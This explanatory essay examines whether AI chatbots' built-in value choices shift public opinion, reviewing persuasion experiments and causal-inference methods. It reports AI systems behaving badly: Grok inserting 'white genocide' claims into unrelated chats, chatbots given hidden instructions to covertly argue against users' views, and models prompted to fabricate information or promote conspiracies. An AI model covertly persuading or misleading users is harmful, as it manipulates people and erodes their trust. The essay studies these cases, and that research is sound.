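# Attributing changes in belief and culture to the value choices built into AI models

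## What it means to trace a change in belief to a model's values

A large part of the public now asks AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about politics, history and morals. The companies that develop these chatbots make value choices when they decide how the chatbots should treat contested matters, including which views to present, when to agree with a user and when to refuse. A handful of companies make these choices for many millions of users, and researchers have begun to ask whether the choices change what whole populations believe, and how anyone could tell.

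In an invented case, support in some country for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone, rises from 40 to 43 percent over five years. In the same period, chatbot use grows from almost nobody to half of all adults. The developer of the most popular chatbot has instructed it to respond to questions about contested policies by summarising the evidence and stating which way it leans. Its summaries on UBI usually come out in favour. The developer could have chosen a different rule, such as giving equal space to the arguments on each side. Did the rule it chose cause the three-point rise? The fact that the two trends coincide is little more than a reason to look further.

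### From a rule to a national average

For the rule to have caused the rise, each of several steps must have happened. The value choice must have changed the behaviour policy, meaning the pattern of responses that the deployed model actually gives. Those responses must have reached people and changed what some of them believed. That change in belief, perhaps after spreading to others, must have been large enough to move the national figure.

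Developers build their value choices into a model mainly through post-training, which shapes how the model answers people after it has learned from bulk text, and through the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. Some developers also publish their choices. Anthropic's 79-page "constitution" for Claude sets out the values the company intends the model to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) examines that document as an act of private rule-making. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes different approaches at other companies: OpenAI's stated aim is "objectivity", Meta says it wants its Llama models to articulate both sides of an issue, and Google at first restricted what its Gemini chatbot would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India.

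Written principles can change a model's behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about a thousand Americans and trained a model on them. Abiri reports that it showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's own list. But a model's behaviour also has sources that nobody chose. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had people read about two little-known events, a 1919 general strike and student protests in 1968. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who read summaries OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote on a neutral request were slightly more liberal than those who read the Wikipedia entries, at 3.57 against 3.47 on a five-point scale. The researchers attribute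 such a slant to what a model learns in training. A developer may be at fault for leaving the slant there, but that is different from having chosen it. Models also don't always follow explicit instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several models to argue for conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused.

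The next link is exposure, and few chatbot conversations touch on any given policy. About half of American adults report using chatbots, and 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies 89.5 percent of what users write in political conversations as information seeking, writing and document work, so much of even political use is practical help that leaves little room for argument. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. Over eight weeks it raised the subject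 in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. A developer can force a subject into unrelated conversations, but users may notice, as they did in May 2025 when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

People who encounter an argument may not accept it, or may not stay persuaded. Velez and colleagues measured a shift of 0.034 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers are spread) from their eight weeks of quiet argument and 0.36 SD from a single openly persuasive conversation. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an initial shift of 0.168 SD shrank to 0.101 SD within three weeks. The title of *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) also describes the shift in users' value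 priorities as temporary. An effect that fades within weeks can contribute to a five-year trend only if something keeps renewing it.

People's beliefs can also change without a matching change in what they say. Costello and colleagues asked their participants to write mock social media posts after the conversation. The models had both raised and lowered belief in a conspiracy theory, but the posts changed a great deal after the debunking conversations and hardly at all after the promoting ones. A researcher who measured only private belief would have misjudged what participants were likely to share.

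At the last link, individual changes have to add up to a wider one, but they may cancel out. The UBI chatbot pushed supporters one way and opponents the other, so Velez and colleagues measured movement toward the side it had argued for. Averaging support would have hidden part of the effect. A national average can also move when nobody has changed their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach voting age.

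Suppose half of adults use the chatbot, 60 percent of users at some point see its answers on UBI, and seeing them raises a person's chance of supporting the policy by two percentage points. The direct effect is to raise national support by 0.5 × 0.6 × 2, or 0.6 points, a fifth of the three-point rise. The answers would have to raise each exposed person's chance of support by ten points to account for the whole rise directly. Conversations between people could add to the effect, and rival chatbots that lean the other way could reduce it.

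### Compared with what?

Claiming that the rule caused the rise means claiming that support would have been different under another rule. A counterfactual is what would have happened under a stated alternative. If support would have stood at 42 percent under the equal-space rule, the developer's actual rule accounts for one point of the three-point rise. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from people who lived under the alternative or something close to it.

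The estimate is wrong when users and non-users differ in their views for reasons other than the chatbot. A wave of layoffs might lead people to use chatbots for help with job applications and also make a universal basic income more attractive to them. Users would then favour a basic income more than non-users even if no chatbot had ever mentioned it. This is called confounding, where a third factor affects both the exposure (chatbot use) and the outcome (support for a basic income). Random assignment removes it because who gets the chatbot no longer depends on who lost their job.

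Spillover, an effect that reaches people outside the exposed group, biases comparisons even when researchers assign exposure at random. For example, a woman hears an argument from a chatbot and repeats it to her husband, who has never used one. If the chatbot raises support by four points among users and by two among their families, comparing the two groups shows a difference of only two points. This understates the effect on users by half and misses the effect on families.

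Even with both problems solved, the question "did the chatbot change people's views?" is incomplete without a stated alternative. The alternative could be no chatbot, a rival chatbot, or the same chatbot with one rule changed, and the answer may differ for each.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and partners, measured British participants' belief in true and false statements before and after they researched topics such as immigration and climate change. Research increased belief in true statements relative to false ones by an estimated 0.26 in the units of the study's statistical model. Whether participants used a chatbot or a search engine made almost no difference (0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13), and this held for each of the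 three model families tested, GPT, Claude and Mistral. In a further trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue for a side or flatter the user's existing view, which also made almost no difference compared with the default instructions (0.03).

Their results on political opinion show that the effect attributed to a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. Participants who researched a topic with a chatbot moved toward progressive positions on it, and those who used a search engine moved just as far. Someone who had studied only the chatbot group would have reported that chatbots push people to the left. The chatbot caused the shift relative to not looking anything up, but not relative to looking it up elsewhere. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, report a similar pattern for knowledge of crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than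 people with no help, but not substantively more than people with Google.

People often switch between these baselines in public arguments. Burn-Murdoch argued in the *Financial Times* in March 2026 that chatbots draw people toward moderate, expert-aligned positions, whereas social media over-represents the radical left and right. In the same analysis, Grok steers conversations toward the centre-right, which pushes most people to the right. Grok is therefore a moderating influence compared with a social media feed, but a conservative one compared with the views its users already hold. UnHerd (2026) attacked the analysis's method, but better data would not settle which baseline matters.

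Isolating the effect of a value choice requires comparing a chatbot with itself after changing one rule. Rival chatbots differ in their intended values, but also in training data, safety filters, interface and audience, and any of these could cause a difference between their users. Changing a single rule keeps the other factors constant. Such changes can matter, despite the null result from GPT-4o's altered instructions. When Costello and colleagues added an instruction to give only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. How much a rule matters depends on its content and on what the developer would have put in its place.

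### Effects of causes and causes of effects

So far the question has been what a given rule does. In the invented case, support has already risen, and someone wants to know why. John Stuart Mill distinguished these two kinds of question in 1843. According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), he thought the effects of a given cause are usually much easier to study than the causes of a given effect. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, adds that finding the causes of effects is very much the business of courts, which have to assign responsibility or blame.

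*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) works through such a legal case. More than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. Trials and patient records bear directly on whether it can. When a woman is known to have taken the drug and fallen ill, only the relation between those two facts is uncertain. Courts often ask whether she would have stayed healthy "but for" the drug. The answer can depend on whether that means but for taking it at all, but for taking 80 milligrams instead of 40, or but for a third year on it, because each version compares what happened with a different counterfactual.

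Even a perfect experiment leaves the individual question partly open. Suppose researchers assign people at random to the chatbot under its actual rule or under the equal-space rule, and 43 percent of the first group end up supporting UBI, against 40 percent of the second. Now take one supporter from the first group. How probable is it that the rule made her a supporter? Dawid and Musio call this the probability of causation, and show that such data can only place it between two bounds. With RR for the ratio of the two rates, here 43/40, the lower bound is

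1 − 1/RR = 1 − 40/43 ≈ 0.07.

The upper bound is the rate of non-support under the alternative rule divided by the rate of support under the actual one. This is 60/43, which is greater than one, so the answer could be anywhere from 7 to 100 percent. The range is this wide because no trial can show how the same person would have responded to both rules. The averages would be the same whether the actual rule won over three people in a hundred and put off nobody, or won over 43 and put off 40.

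The average matters for a national trend, and the trial estimates it well. But the list of possible causes of a change across a country is endless. *Why ask Why?* (Gelman and Imbens, 2013) argues that a "why" question does not in general have a well-defined answer, even when the researcher has all possible data. In its example, a company's sales suddenly drop. Executives can suspect a bad television advertisement, late coupons or undelivered emails, and reach a short list by elimination. Or they can vary the mix of advertising between regions and measure the effect of each part. The paper recommends treating every "why" as a sign that the current explanation is missing something, and then answering it with "what if" questions about particular causes. "Why" questions are still useful. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (Gelman, 2010) says that they motivate much, perhaps most, social science,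 while "what if" questions are narrower and "more doable".

Experiments suit the forward question because the experimenter chooses the cause, randomly assigns who receives it, and then waits for the outcome. Researchers can do none of this for a rise in support that has already happened. In the invented case, though, they can still study how much lower support would be today if the developer had used the equal-space rule. Gelman and Imbens count this as a forward question, although it concerns the past, because it specifies a cause and an alternative. Answering it still requires a record of what the chatbot told people, which often doesn't exist, and researchers cannot go back and put new questions to last year's model. Metaxa and Engler point out that models change without notice, that many answers vanish when the user closes the page, and that personal settings make one user's answers differ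 from another's.

### Judging those who set the values

Citizens can judge the people who set a model's values by results only if someone can trace the results to those values. Without attribution, developers get neither blame for rules that mislead a country nor credit for rules that inform it, and accusations of mass manipulation are hard to prove or refute. Citizens can also judge the people who set these values on other grounds. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a system's good performance cannot settle what gives anyone the right to set its objectives. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public help draft and revise a model's principles, whatever effects the present ones have had. These arguments hold even if attribution fails, and people would then have to rely on them more. But a regulator who wants to penalise harm, or a developer who wants to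 defend a rule by its consequences, has to show what the model's values caused.

There are four views on how far anyone can establish that chain. The first is that randomised experiments can tie changes of opinion to a model's behaviour. Its supporters cite work such as the study with nearly 77,000 British participants described in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Supporters of the second view accept those experiments but think chatbots change opinions very little in everyday use, which leaves little to attribute. The third view is that short experiments miss the most important effects, which appear only after people, media and competitors have adjusted to the technology and to one another. The fourth is that even a large and real change would have too many causes for anyone to attribute it to one developer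 or one choice.

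## The view that experiments can tie opinion change to a model's behaviour

To measure how the chatbot's rule on basic income affects opinion, a researcher could recruit 20,000 people and randomly assign each of them to one of two versions of the chatbot. One version follows the developer's actual rule and says which way the evidence leans, while the other follows the equal-space rule. A month later the researcher asks everyone whether they support a basic income. If support is two percentage points higher in the first group, the developer's rule raised support by about two points among these people, compared with the equal-space rule. On the first of the four views, this procedure is enough to tie beliefs to a model's behaviour, and researchers have already done much of the work.

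The coin removes confounding because it takes no account of who anyone is. People who have lost their jobs land in the two groups in roughly equal numbers, and so do people who differ in ways that nobody thought to measure. In symbols, each person has two possible answers, Y(1) under the actual rule and Y(0) under the equal-space rule, and the researcher sees only one of them. Since the coin is independent of both, each group is a fair sample of everyone, and

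average Y in the heads group − average Y in the tails group ≈ average of Y(1) − Y(0).

Chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. With support near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points for groups of 1,000 and 1.4 points for groups of 10,000. The researcher also has to make sure the two versions differ in only one behaviour. If the equal-space chatbot also writes longer answers, the two-point gap combines the effects of the rule and the length.

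### Levers in a developer's hands

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of such experiments. In Britain, 76,977 adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

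Prompting alone made a clear difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, 27 percent more. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, but the gain depended heavily on the method and the model. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had almost no effect. The gains came from a reward model, a second model that predicts how far each possible reply would move the user and picks the best of at least twelve at every turn. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already post-trained extensively gained only 0.63 points on a base of 9.8.

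Other factors that people often worry about mattered less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times more computing power in a model's initial training would add 1.59 points, and giving the model personal information about the user added 0.43. Developers decide how to post-train and prompt their models, so by these results they control much of a chatbot's persuasive power.

The comparison closest to a real product decision is between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size and different only in post-training. The newer version shifted people's opinions 3.5 points further, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The experiment ties both differences to OpenAI's update as a whole, but outsiders don't know what the company changed, so they can't attribute either one to a particular value choice.

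Some experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a single behaviour. The more factual claims a model made, the more it persuaded, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that the inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, restricted an AI persuader to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human writer. Its effect fell by 4.2 points (95 percent interval 2.8 to 5.5), and its lead over elite debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The length and speed of the chatbot's replies together changed how far it moved political opinions, though few people would think of setting them as a political decision.

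### One instruction, different models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants, run in August and November 2025. Chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage or about lower college fees for illegal immigrants. On the immigration question in the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 by 18.8, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. In the second, each chatbot argued against what the participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7 percent of people, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. These pooled estimates have standard errors of three to five points, too large to distinguish models ranked next to each other. On the minimum wage alone, the gap between Claude (16.7) and Grok (10.7) is about three times its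 standard error.

Because the researchers assigned the models at random, differences between their users can't explain that gap. But the models differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one rule. Chen and colleagues also compared each model with itself, with and without the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the British experiments. The prompt reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August. Claude's small gains from the prompt were within the margin of error. The effect of a rule therefore depends on the model that follows it, and a regulator couldn't apply an estimate from one company's chatbot to another's, or to the same company's next release.

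### Slant without an order to persuade

All of these chatbots had instructions to persuade people, but the Yale study of historical summaries included a condition without such instructions. Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read Wikipedia's account of the two events, GPT-4o's default account, or accounts that GPT-4o wrote with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

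| Text | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The default summaries moved readers by 0.14 SD relative to Wikipedia. This effect was small and not statistically significant within any one group of liberals, moderates or conservatives. Wikipedia's editors and GPT-4o also write differently in ways unrelated to politics, so slant may not fully explain the effect. The gap of 0.31 between the two deliberately framed versions is better evidence about slant, since the same model wrote both. Readers saw summaries of only two events, although GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events in tests without readers.

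Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, said in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. An experiment with a single reading can't test whether the effects compound.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that seemed neutral but framed the United States budget in terms of a value such as fiscal conservatism, which is closer to an ordinary value choice. It concludes that subtle framing can shape people's judgements without misinformation or open partisanship. It also describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models changed how people divided a budget, even when the bias went against their own party.

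### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Writing assistants can influence people who never ask a chatbot for its view. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3. Hidden instructions steered the model toward praising social media for one group and criticising it for the other.

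The suggestions affected the posts and also people's answers to a survey afterwards. Forty-five percent of people who received suggestions favourable to social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable suggestions and 0.19 with the critical ones. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those whose opinion matched the suggestions thought they were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose opinion didn't.

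*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two newer experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of standardised tests moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes moved less, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect. Attitudes also shifted among the 30 percent or so who accepted none of the suggested words, but participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so that comparison isn't randomised.

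For the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks in advance, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. People who used the assistant again moved toward its side, while the control group's opinions stayed the same. Most of those who used it considered it reasonable and balanced. Warning them about its bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference to the shift.

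*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why people don't notice the influence. The study replayed writing sessions to 19 participants in interviews and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. A suggestion usually appeared about two seconds after the writer paused, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. Writers then judged the suggestion instead of continuing to look for their own idea, and built on what they had read. They still felt in full control because they could edit the text. Asking users whether an assistant changed their minds would therefore miss much of its influence, whereas comparing randomly assigned groups can detect influence that users don't notice.

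Warnings have more effect in open conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28 percent less effective at correcting the misconception.

### How long one conversation lasts

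A change in opinion measured minutes after a conversation may fade within a day. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained one month after their first experiment. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, reports that conversations with GPT-4 meant to weaken people's views left them less confident for up to 21 days, while conversations meant to strengthen their views had no detectable effect. Changes in feelings toward political opponents may fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans after five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy, but most of the effect was gone a week later.

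Follow-ups over longer periods are easy to misread. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue for legal markets in kidneys. People who talked with it rated such markets at 3.95 on a nine-point scale before the conversation and 4.27 eighteen weeks later. That rise is statistically significant, and Sheen counts it as lasting change. But comparing people only with their own earlier answers loses the benefit of random assignment, since opinion may have drifted for other reasons. The proper test compares their change with the control group's, and that difference was no longer significant at seven or eighteen weeks. A small lasting effect could easily have been missed, however, because the sample had shrunk from 632 people to 350, with only about 85 of them in the control group.

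The measured effect of a conversation can shrink over time because the treated people return to their old view, or because the control group adopts the new view for other reasons. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports that conversations correcting a misconception at first worked better than a textbook passage, and that this lead shrank over two months, though both still worked better than a neutral conversation. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses Corbett and Tangen's trial of such conversations, in which the gap between the corrective and neutral groups narrowed by 15.8 points over time. Belief in the misconception rebounded by 6.0 points in the corrective group and fell by 9.8 points in the neutral group, which had received no correction. The change in the neutral group therefore accounted for about 62 percent of the apparent fading, or between 39 and 49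 percent if people who dropped out of that group still believed the misconception much more strongly than the analysis assumes.

### Ordinary rules and ordinary use

Most of these experiments tell a chatbot to persuade people of a position, such as support for a $15 minimum wage. Developers don't normally do this, and may instead tell a chatbot to summarise the evidence or give each side equal space. The largest effects show what a chatbot could do if its developer wanted it to persuade people, and they probably overstate the effects of milder rules. Luettgau and colleagues found that even telling GPT-4o to argue for a side barely affected what people learned from it, although they measured knowledge rather than policy opinions.

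Experimenters can reply that random assignment works as well for a mild rule as for a strong one, though detecting a smaller effect takes more participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the default slant in the Yale study, a researcher needs about 800 people in each group. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 80,000 per group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the effect. A study of that size is expensive for a university, but it would involve only a small share of users at a company with hundreds of millions of them. Strong manipulations may also become less artificial. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, called bias explicitly built into AI interactions "a very plausible scenario".

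Exposure is a harder problem, because every participant in a persuasion experiment has the conversation, usually for pay. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that people may not choose to sustain long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. One remedy is to measure exposure separately and multiply it by the trial's average effect, as in the invented case, where half of adults used the chatbot and 60 percent of them saw its answers. This assumes that people who seek out such conversations respond like the average participant. Suppose a trial finds an average effect of ten points, but only a tenth of the population would choose to discuss the subject, and they move by only four points because they already know it well. Multiplying the trial's average by exposure predicts a national shift of one point, when the true direct effect is 0.4 points.

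Researchers can avoid that assumption by randomly assigning people to chatbots and letting them choose what to talk about. The measured effect then reflects how often the subject comes up and who raises it. Velez and colleagues did this for eight weeks and found a shift about a tenth as large as that from a single openly persuasive conversation.

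## The view that everyday chatbot use changes opinions very little

People mostly use chatbots for work, school and household tasks. Supporters of the second view accept that a chatbot can change someone's mind in a nine-minute argument about the minimum wage, but they point out that few people have such arguments outside paid studies.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part; getting people's attention is difficult, and then changing their views is even harder. Simon cites an estimate that a campaign using AI pays between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 using traditional methods. A chatbot's messages cost almost nothing to produce, but the campaign still has to pay to reach people, so it saves about half at most.

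Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue experts. This lack of evidence supports the view less than it might seem to, because an ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points and could easily miss a real shift of one or two points.

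### An old gap between experiments and campaigns

Political scientists had a similar debate long before chatbots. Researchers in the "minimal effects" tradition argue that campaigns and the media change few people's votes or opinions. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and found minimal persuasive effects in general elections. In 2020 Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported small effects for political advertising across 59 randomised experiments.

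Persuasion experiments had often found much larger effects, and the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain the difference in 1959. Experimenters make everyone hear the message and usually measure opinions soon afterwards. Audiences outside the laboratory choose what to listen to, often messages they already agree with. John Zaller's 1992 account of public opinion divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. People who follow politics closely receive many messages but are hard to persuade, while people with weaker views often don't hear them. Velez and colleagues, including Kalla, use the same division to explain why a chatbot might persuade people in a survey but barely affect them in daily life.

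### Eight weeks of covert argument

For their basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled on a platform that resembled commercial chatbots. The platform offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations, and ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants could bring a file of preferences from the chatbot they already used. For four weeks they did paid tasks on the platform, such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would be familiar with the chatbot before it tried to persuade any of them.

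In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

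The hidden instruction told the chatbot to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes or automation. In those conversations, it was to mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it was not to raise the subject.

The researchers picked a subject that favoured the chatbot, since few Americans have firm views on basic income and it fits into everyday talk about work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see it mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, making the same changes for all three groups. Even so, only 60 percent of the covert group had seen a mention by the end. The mentions must have clustered among some users, because people in the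 group held about 65 conversations each, and if the 3.4 percent that touched on the subject had been spread evenly, about nine in ten people would have seen one.

The researchers measured attitudes with three questions about basic income. Compared with people who had used the unmodified chatbot, the covert group shifted by 0.034 SD, with a 95 percent interval from just below zero to 0.069. That shift is equivalent to 1 percentage point of support for a payment of $1,500 a month and is not distinguishable from zero. The 0.36 SD shift from the open conversation is equivalent to 21 points. The researchers also asked one of the questions in seven weekly surveys. They found no significant effect in any of them and no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

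The upper end of the interval is more informative than the estimate, because it makes an effect much above 0.07 SD unlikely for this instruction and period. In the invented country, where half of adults use the chatbot, a one-point shift among users would account for half a point of the three-point rise in support. The developer there also never told its chatbot to bring the subject up.

### The people it reached

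The 0.034 SD figure is an intent-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone assigned to the covert chatbot with everyone assigned to the unmodified one, including people who never saw anything about basic income. It is the right measure of how opinion changes among a chatbot's users when its developer adds such an instruction, but it understates the effect on people who saw the chatbot's arguments.

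Comparing users who saw the argument with users who didn't would bring back confounding, so the researchers used the random assignment instead. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (The figure of 60 percent is higher partly because it counts any mention of the subject.) If the instruction affected people only through those conversations, the whole average effect must come from about half the group, and the effect on that half is

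0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

Velez and colleagues report 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. This is the complier average causal effect, the effect on people who received the treatment when assigned to it and would not have received it otherwise. The calculation also assumes that the assignment kept nobody from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard, which is safe here because the unmodified chatbot argued the relevant side to only about 1 percent of its users. The assumption that the assignment affected opinions only through such arguments is slightly less safe, since a hedged mention that didn't count as an argument might still have influenced someone.

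By this estimate, rarity alone can't explain the result. If the covert arguments had worked as well as the open conversation on everyone they reached, the group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual average was a fifth of that. The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of the covert instruction. Missed exposure accounts for a factor of two, and the covert arguments' weaker effect on the people who saw them accounts for the other factor of five.

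One likely reason is that the arguments were brief. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. The models had larger effects in a separate trial before the launch, where single conversations about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Modest repetition did not make up for the brevity. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

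Timing may explain another part of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. People chose when to have those conversations, so this is only weak evidence. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted. If it had faded as GPT-4o's effect did in the British experiments, about 0.14 SD would have remained after a month.

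### A one-sided rule and a balanced one

Before the main experiment, the researchers paid the same participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, in a test that more closely resembles an ordinary value choice. They instructed the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give both sides roughly equal weight. The difference in opinion between the two conditions shrank from 0.168 to 0.101 SD in three weeks. After nine weeks it was about 0.03 SD and no longer significant.

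Changing a rule from balanced to one-sided can therefore change opinions when people discuss the subject at length. The effect came mainly from two questions about harm. Eight weeks after the first measurement, participants who had used the one-sided chatbot were still less likely, by about 0.1 SD, to say that scientists agree social media is harmful. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and they tested five questions in seven surveys, so the pattern needs to be replicated. Still, it suggests that a belief about what experts think may last longer than the opinion it supports.

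### The cost of being noticed

A developer could try to get a larger effect by raising the subject more often or arguing harder. Velez and colleagues think users would notice, because some noticed even the restrained version. People in the covert group were more likely than the control group to say that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). The attempt to persuade was much more obvious in the open conversation, which users rated 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat on trying to persuade them.

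On this argument, persuasion that works is overt, which makes it easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. The evidence that companies would lose customers is thin, however. The covert group reported no less trust in the platform and sent about as many messages as everyone else. Its willingness to continue was 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers added these ratings late in the study, and the differences only just passed the usual threshold for significance. A company whose users have years of saved conversations might decide to accept such a loss.

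### How often politics comes up

A chatbot has its best chance to influence someone when that person raises politics first. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from a week in late September. About 5.75 percent of American conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01 percent, people asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic produces such figures by having Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each.

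*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses the company's data from April and May 2026, found that about half a percent of American conversations were about politics, roughly the same share as home furnishing. This figure counts conversations mainly about politics and public records. The 5.75 percent figure is much higher because it includes academic research on policy and help with government services. Only 3 percent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

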